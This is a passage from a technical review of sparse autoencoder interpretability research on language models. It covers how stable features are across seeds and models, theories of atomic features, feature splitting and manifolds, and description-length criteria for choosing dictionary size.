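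The later experiment closest to Anthropic's setup is in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Lan, Torr and colleagues trained two L1 SAEs with different seeds on a one-layer transformer that had been trained on simple children's stories. The two SAEs' features matched one-to-one, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9. The SAE's seed alone may therefore not explain why the median correlation between A/1 and B/1 was only 0.72. But cosine similarity and activation correlation are different measures, and Anthropic's two SAEs were also trained on different tokens.

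To estimate how reliably each feature recurs, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active on each token. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average feature recurred in about 75% of them. That is well above Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the two studies used different models and layers, and Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match.

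About 52% of the features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. An L1 SAE with a similar number of active features had 81% stable features and only 0.3% unstable ones, but it was less accurate, explaining 83% of the variance in the activations compared with 89% for TopK.

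Removing some of the stable features clearly worsened both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Removing four times as many unstable features, to compensate for the fact that they fire less often and more weakly, did much less damage. Unstable features more often respond to surface details. Automatically written descriptions mention a substring for 39% of unstable features, compared with 11% of stable ones. Phrases and grammatical roles are more common among the stable features.

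Two features that point in similar directions might still activate on different text. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, using three SAE seeds on Pythia 70M. The median correlation between the activations of matched features was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for a feature's second-best match, so matching by direction had paired the right features.

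Lim and colleagues also found that a feature is more likely to recur if its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary point in similar directions. They had expected the opposite because they thought every SAE would have to find an isolated direction but could divide a crowded region in many ways. The features of a split family tend to point in similar directions, so being in one doesn't necessarily make a feature less reproducible.

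The share of features that recur also depends on how many are active per token. With 64 active features per token, 64% of the features recurred in all three SAEs, compared with just 3% with 256 active features in an activation space of only 512 dimensions. Most features in the latter dictionary rarely fired, but even among those that fired more often, only about 16% were stable.

Part of the instability across seeds comes from the training method rather than the model. An SAE's encoder only approximates the best sparse description of each activation vector, and the dictionary then learns from that approximation. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes a method that computes the sparse description separately for every sample before each update to the dictionary. This method produced dictionaries that agreed substantially more across seeds, in both vision and language models.

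### Different features in the same subspace

A feature that doesn't recur may still reflect real structure in the model. For example, if a model stores many features in a single plane, one SAE may represent the plane with one set of directions and a second SAE with a rotated set. No individual feature would recur, even though both dictionaries cover the same plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed that this can happen in an artificial example. They created 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in one plane, and trained TopK SAEs on mixtures of them. The SAEs recovered the first 80 features almost every time. Features from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs and matched the true features poorly.

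GPT-2's unstable features show a similar but much less tidy pattern. They occupy an effective 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable features. The main directions among one SAE's unstable features also describe those of another SAE well. But any two subspaces that each fill more than half the space overlap considerably, so this is weaker evidence of a shared subspace than the plane in the artificial example. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions in one SAE did almost as well on an SAE with a different seed, which is better evidence that the region is distinctive. The researchers accept that rotation within a shared subspace may not explain every unstable feature.

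### Different language models

Transformers A and B are about as alike as two separately trained models can be. In an early test on less similar models, Lan and colleagues paired features by activation correlation, as in the 2023 comparison, then measured whether the paired features' decoder directions were arranged similarly in the two models. One measure, SVCCA, looks for linear combinations of each model's dimensions that correlate across the paired features. The other, RSA, computes the distances between all the features within each model and correlates the two sets of distances. As a baseline, they paired the features at random.

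Between a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. The RSA score was only 0.195, compared with less than 0.001 for random pairs. The arrangements of features in the two models are therefore related, but the distances between features agree only weakly.

The scores also describe a selected minority of features. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that fired mainly on punctuation or similar tokens, pairs that shared a feature with another pair, and pairs with no keyword in common among the tokens that activated them most strongly. These filters usually left 10–30% of the pairs. When they compared a trained Pythia 70M with a version whose weights were mostly random, the similarity was very low, but only about 1% of the pairs remained after filtering.

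Gröger and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution about overall geometry. Lim and colleagues report that the study found most of the apparent convergence between models on global similarity measures disappears after calibration, while agreement about which items are close neighbours remains. The study compared how models represent inputs, not feature directions, so it doesn't directly contradict the Gemma result.

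Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, returned to individual features. They used four models of about one billion parameters from different families: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. These models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first found short stretches of text that ended at the same place in all four. They could then compare activations at those points. Their median correlations provide the reference values that the 2023 comparison lacked:

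| Comparison | Median activation correlation |
|---|---|
| Raw activation dimensions, different models | 0.14 |
| Separate SAEs, different models | 0.45 |
| Separate SAEs, same model, different SAE seeds | 0.77 |
| One shared dictionary, different models | 0.79 |

The first three rows use best matches, as in 2023. The median falls to 0.77 when only the SAE's seed changes, and to 0.45 when the model changes too. Much of the disagreement between separate SAEs therefore comes from the SAEs rather than the models. However, the 0.77 comes from a single pair of SAEs for Qwen3, and Anthropic's 0.72 isn't exactly comparable because its SAEs were smaller and of a different type.

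The shared dictionary in the last row has 32,768 features, with a separate encoder and decoder for each model. On average it explains 96.6% as much variance as a separate SAE for each model, so a common set of features can describe all four models well. But the correlation is high partly because training rewards the encoders for selecting the same features and for producing activations from which the other models can be reconstructed. In a smaller experiment, removing the reward for reconstructing other models lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70.

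Ognev and colleagues therefore also built dictionaries from three of the models, froze them, and trained only a new encoder and decoder for the fourth. The fourth model's features correlated with those of the others just as strongly, at 0.785, and its reconstruction explained about 98% as much variance as a separate SAE. So the fourth model could use a dictionary it had not influenced, although its encoder had learned to follow the other models' feature activations.

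*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translated the activations of several models into a shared space and trained one SAE there, with 32 active features per input. On matching inputs, any two of the source models had about 24 of those 32 features in common. The overlap was just as high for OLMo, which was not used to train the SAE. As with SharedSAE, this shows that a learned translation can bring the models into agreement, but not that separate SAEs would find the same features.

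Models may also use a shared feature differently. In Ognev and colleagues' dictionary, a written description that fitted a feature well in one model usually fitted it well in the others, even though training had not rewarded this. Scores for each feature's effect on the output agreed less between models, with an average correlation of 0.48. Strengthening the same feature generally moved all the models towards the same concept, but some features that detect single tokens had no such effect.

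## Whether a true set of features exists

A feature that recurs across seeds may still not be a unit that the model uses. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that such units exist, and that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would return an idealized set of "true features". These would form families with similar directions because their members affect the output in similar ways. For example, several features might fire on full stops in different contexts, and all of them would predict a token that starts with a space and a capital letter. An SAE with a small dictionary can't represent every member of a family separately, so it learns one less precise feature in their place.

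If the conjecture holds, researchers don't need to know the correct dictionary size in advance, because a small dictionary is a usable summary of a large one. The 2023 dictionaries apparently did not contain the full set of features, since researchers kept finding more features, and rarer ones, as they made the dictionaries larger.

"Towards Monosemanticity" takes no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description. It also suggests that some concepts might vary continuously, so that the model represents them as a curve or surface, which it calls a feature manifold. If so, there may be no single correct finite set of directions, and no correct number of features.

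Bricken and colleagues were also surprised to find hundreds of features for "the" in different contexts, such as "the" in physics. A model could instead represent "the" and "physics" separately and combine them. The researchers suspected that the L1 penalty might be pushing the SAE towards combined features, but they thought the model probably uses them to some extent as well. A combined feature can make sharper predictions than two separate features, whose contributions to the logit of each possible next word are added together.

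### Why the penalty favours combinations

Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" as perpendicular unit vectors $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{s}$, and its activation for a blue square is $\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{s}$. An SAE with separate features reconstructs this activation exactly by using both at strength 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. An SAE with a "blue square" feature can also reconstruct it exactly, using the single direction $(\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{s})/\sqrt{2}$ at strength $\sqrt{2}$, for an L1 penalty of about 1.41.

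In the earlier example of three colours and three shapes, an SAE with enough features for all nine combinations can therefore cut its penalty by 29% on every input without losing any accuracy. The reduction grows with the number of attributes. Four attributes with three values each need either 12 separate features, with a penalty of 4 per input, or 81 combined features, with a penalty of 2.

The model in this example represents colour and shape separately, yet the SAE does better by combining them. Finding a "blue square" feature in a large dictionary is therefore not evidence that the model has one.

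### Features that fire only with another

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) generalises this kind of reasoning. It studies the L1 objective without requiring a simple encoder to compute the activations, and derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet.

One condition concerns pairs of features. Let $\theta$ be the angle between their directions, $z$ the second feature's activation and $m$ its average activation, and assume the second feature is sometimes off. At an optimum, $-\cos\theta$ must lie within the range of values that

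$$\frac{z-m}{m}$$

takes on inputs where the first feature is off. Now let the first feature be "dog" and the second "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so $z=0$ and the only value in the range is $-1$. This forces $\cos\theta = 1$, which means that the two features must point in the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both as distinct features.

The reason is much the same as for blue squares. If the "labrador" direction tilts slightly towards "dog", it supplies part of the "dog" component, so the "dog" feature can fire less strongly on labradors and the total sparsity penalty falls. This works only because "dog" is always active when "labrador" is. If "labrador" sometimes fired without "dog", the tilt would add an unwanted "dog" component to the reconstruction, which the SAE could not subtract because feature activations cannot be negative.

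The dictionary can avoid the problem by making the features mutually exclusive. It can replace "dog" with a feature for each breed, which is splitting, or it can keep a "dog" feature that fires only on dogs whose breed has no feature, which is absorption. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as splitting with a leftover category.

To see whether a real SAE meets the condition, Dorrell tested one trained on GPT-2 small's residual stream. None of the about 14 million ordered pairs formed by 3,700 sufficiently active features violated the condition on the kind of web text used for training. Some pairs did violate it on code and on French and German Wikipedia. For example, a feature for French loan words fired widely on French text, including whenever a feature for words like "as" fired.

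The clean result on web text is weaker than one might expect from the number of pairs. A pair can pass because of a single input on which the narrow feature fires strongly without the broad one, so the test detects only nearly perfect hierarchies. The result is still consistent with the theory, which explains why a dictionary might lack a "dog" feature even if GPT-2 has one.

### How far splitting can go

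If two features are active on an input, the SAE can lower the L1 penalty by using a single new feature that points directly at that input instead. A wide enough dictionary can do this for every input. Inputs on the same ray from the SAE's constant offset can share a feature because they differ only in strength, and inputs very close to the offset need no feature.

Splitting therefore stops only when every remaining ray of data has its own feature. In one of Dorrell's simulations, the data formed a cross in two dimensions, and a dictionary with room for 30 features used four, one for each arm. Language-model activations are far more varied. Anthropic's largest dictionary had about one feature for every 60,000 training vectors, so it was far from this limit.

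In a sense, a dictionary of unlimited size returns an idealized set of features, as the 2023 conjecture predicts. But under an L1 penalty, this set describes the individual inputs and grows as the data becomes more varied. It doesn't necessarily contain the units that the model computes with.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reach a more favourable conclusion from different assumptions. They suppose that a model has $M$ basic features, which they call atoms, and that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most $K$ of them. They also require the directions to be well separated. If the columns of $A$ are the directions, then

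$$\|A\mathbf{v}\|_2 \ge \gamma\,\|\mathbf{v}\|_2$$

for some fixed $\gamma > 0$ and every list of coefficients $\mathbf{v}$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries. Two descriptions that use $K$ features each can differ in at most $2K$ coefficients, so this condition prevents them from producing the same vector.

Finally, they assume that all combinations of $K$ atoms occur, with freely varying strengths. Under these assumptions, the efficient dictionary is unique in the sense that no other well-separated dictionary can describe every vector exactly with fewer active features, and a dictionary with fewer features in total must use at least $2K$ of them on some inputs.

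The coloured shapes are not a counterexample, because blue never occurs with red and every strength is 1. If the strengths varied, each ratio of blueness to squareness would need its own "blue square" direction.

A trained SAE is smaller than the full set of atoms and reconstructs activations only approximately. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove that an SAE with $m$ features recovers atom $i$ if the atom is common enough:

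$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, with atoms numbered from most to least common, and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$ or $M$. The sum is the total frequency of the atoms that do not fit in the dictionary. As the dictionary grows, this sum shrinks and the SAE recovers more atoms, starting with the most common. The result requires an SAE that allows $K$ active features per input and comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error.

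The guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary size, so a dictionary 32 times larger guarantees only about 5.7 times as many. SAEs trained on simulated data recovered far more atoms than the guarantee requires.

A further theorem covers hierarchies, such as "pet" with "dog" and "cat" under it. A large enough SAE should have features that fire in the same places as all three, although their directions may differ from the true ones. A medium-sized SAE may have room for only two features, in which case the best two are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat". The general "pet" feature should therefore disappear as the dictionary grows and return when there is room for all three.

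### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. Embedding models turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million texts, allowing 32 active features in the smallest SAE and 128 in the largest. They matched decoder directions one-to-one and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They counted a feature as persistent if it had a match in every larger SAE.

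About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs were persistent. The share was lower at other sizes, and it usually fell when the researchers retrained the smaller SAE with 128 active features:

| Features in the smaller SAE | Gemini, original setting | Gemini, 128 active | Nemotron, original setting | Nemotron, 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59% | 43% | 51% | 41% |
| 4,096 | 73% | 59% | 69% | 64% |
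| 32,768 | 48% | 39% | 39% | 42% |

Matching features by activation instead of direction gave a persistent share of 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron at 4,096 features. Changing the seed of the smaller Gemini SAE had little effect on this share. In SAEs with 16,384 features or more, common features were much more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts.

SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. The researchers compared this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data varies most. At most 15% of PCA directions matched, and typically only about 1% did. Some of the collections overlapped, which may have raised the higher SAE figures.

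The third prediction had mixed support. In Gemini's 512-feature SAE, the best feature for words beginning with "a" fired on 96% of test words beginning with "ab". This fell to 24% in the 2,048-feature SAE but was back at 95% in the largest. Such dips disappeared when the researchers gave smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest, though they did not include the 2,048-feature size in this control. The main cause of splitting here may therefore be too strict a limit on active features rather than too small a dictionary.

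These results count against the idea that larger dictionaries simply replace broad features with narrow ones. They are weaker evidence that the persistent features are atoms. Patterns in the text alone could also make common features persist, and the researchers did not repeat the test on a model with random weights. The 2023 conjecture is about language models that predict the next token, which the researchers also did not test.

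### Nearly parallel directions

The two theories differ mainly in which dictionaries they allow. Peng and colleagues limit the number of active features and exclude directions that are too close together. The L1 objective does neither, and it penalizes stronger feature activations as well as the use of more features.

The separation condition limits how close two directions can be. If two directions of length one have a cosine similarity of 0.95 and coefficients of 1 and $-1$, their weighted sum has length $\sqrt{2 - 2(0.95)}$, or about 0.32. The vector of coefficients has length $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The ratio of the first length to the second is about 0.22, so $\gamma$ can be no larger than that. At a cosine similarity of 0.99, the limit is 0.1. A dictionary that keeps adding closer neighbours will eventually break the condition for any fixed $\gamma$.

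Combined features can violate the condition even when no two of them are close. The directions for "blue square" and "red circle" add up to the same vector as those for "blue circle" and "red square". If an SAE may use two features at a time, it can describe that vector in two ways, so no positive $\gamma$ satisfies the condition. The theory therefore excludes the nine-feature dictionary at this setting, while the L1 penalty favours it.

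The atomic theory also differs from the original conjecture in how it explains clusters of similar features. Bricken and colleagues expected families of true features to lie very close together. Peng and colleagues think such clusters are mixtures that share an atom, and that a larger SAE with a suitable limit on active features should separate them. In their one example, Gemini features for words beginning with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.14 in a 32,768-feature SAE to 0.01 in a 131,072-feature one, although the larger SAE also allowed twice as many active features.

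### Curves instead of directions

Both theories describe activations as sums of separate directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that the basic unit is often a curve or surface. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that differed mainly in one continuous quantity, such as an age, a temperature or a colour, and used PCA to plot the activations. Activations for similar values lay close together on smooth, often curved shapes, and those for the days of the week formed a loop.

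They also moved activations gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", and the model's predictions changed smoothly. This shows that the region between the two days affects the output. The smooth change is less clear evidence for a curve, because mixing two separate features would probably also change the predictions gradually.

An SAE can represent a curve with a small group of features that work together along its whole length. It can also cover the curve with narrow features that each fire on one stretch, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. The SAE can always cut a curve into shorter pieces, so tiling has no natural stopping point. With only twenty directions spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours are 18 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.95. Different seeds could also cut the same curve in different places, which would make individual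 features unstable even if the curve were real.

On artificial data with known manifolds, small groups of features represented the shapes best when the SAE used about four features per input. With fewer features per input, the SAE scattered each shape across unrelated groups, and with more, many redundant features fired on each point. Bhalla and colleagues report that in practice, SAEs mix the two strategies, so the shape is hard to see in any single feature.

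Peng and colleagues reply that ordinary features can also produce curves. By inspection, they picked out twelve features for months in the largest Gemini SAE. The activations of these features alone arranged the 366 dates of the year in a pattern like the one in the full embeddings. But the twelve features could equally be tiles on a curve. A larger dictionary might help to tell which they are, since atoms should persist while tiles should become narrower, but Peng and colleagues did not run that test.

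### Description length

A researcher who cannot identify the true features still has to choose a dictionary size. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the SAE that gives the shortest description of the activations at a fixed level of error. If $L_0$ features out of $D$ are active and each strength takes $B$ bits, an input needs at most about

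$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. Sparser descriptions need fewer strengths, but a larger dictionary makes it more expensive to specify which features are active.

An SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 features, 65 of them active, needs about 1,405 bits to describe each token's activations if each active feature's strength takes 7 bits. Sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one feature for every possible 128-token text would need about 2,006. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 for this dictionary, apparently because they multiplied the bits that identify the feature by the bits for its strength instead of adding them. The ordinary SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin than their figure implies, and unlike the other two it loses some information.

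The same idea gives a rule for splitting. Suppose two features, A and B, are each present on 10% of inputs, and the SAE can add a third feature for "A and B". Adding it always reduces the average number of active features, but it doesn't always reduce the description length. If A and B are independent, they occur together on 1% of inputs, and the third feature raises the description length from 0.94 to 0.95 bits, ignoring activation strengths. If they occur together on 5% of inputs, it lowers the length to 0.86 bits. The rule therefore favours a combined feature only when A and B occur together often enough.

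Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the criterion on images of handwritten digits. The SAE with the shortest description had features for pen strokes that many digits share. Sparser SAEs learned features that resembled whole digits, while denser ones learned small fragments. Bricken and colleagues had earlier tried a similar measure on their transformer and found that it did not generally match how interpretable the features were. They compared SAEs with different reconstruction errors, whereas Ayonrinde and colleagues' method holds the error fixed. The digit experiment does not show that holding it fixed solves the problem for language models.

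The criterion also depends on how one counts the bits. Suppose there are three equally common colours and three equally common shapes. Coding each feature separately takes about 5.5 bits for the six basic features and 4.5 for the nine combinations, so the criterion favours the combinations even though colour and shape are independent. Coding one colour and then one shape takes about 3.2 bits, the same as coding one of the nine combinations, so the criterion favours neither.

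A better code also shortens the description of hierarchical features. It can record whether an animal is present and, only if one is, whether it is a bird. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that this code is always shorter than one with separate features for "bird" and "any other animal", although it has more active features on average. Minimising description length can therefore keep the general feature where a sparsity penalty would remove it, provided the SAE's design allows one feature to depend on another.
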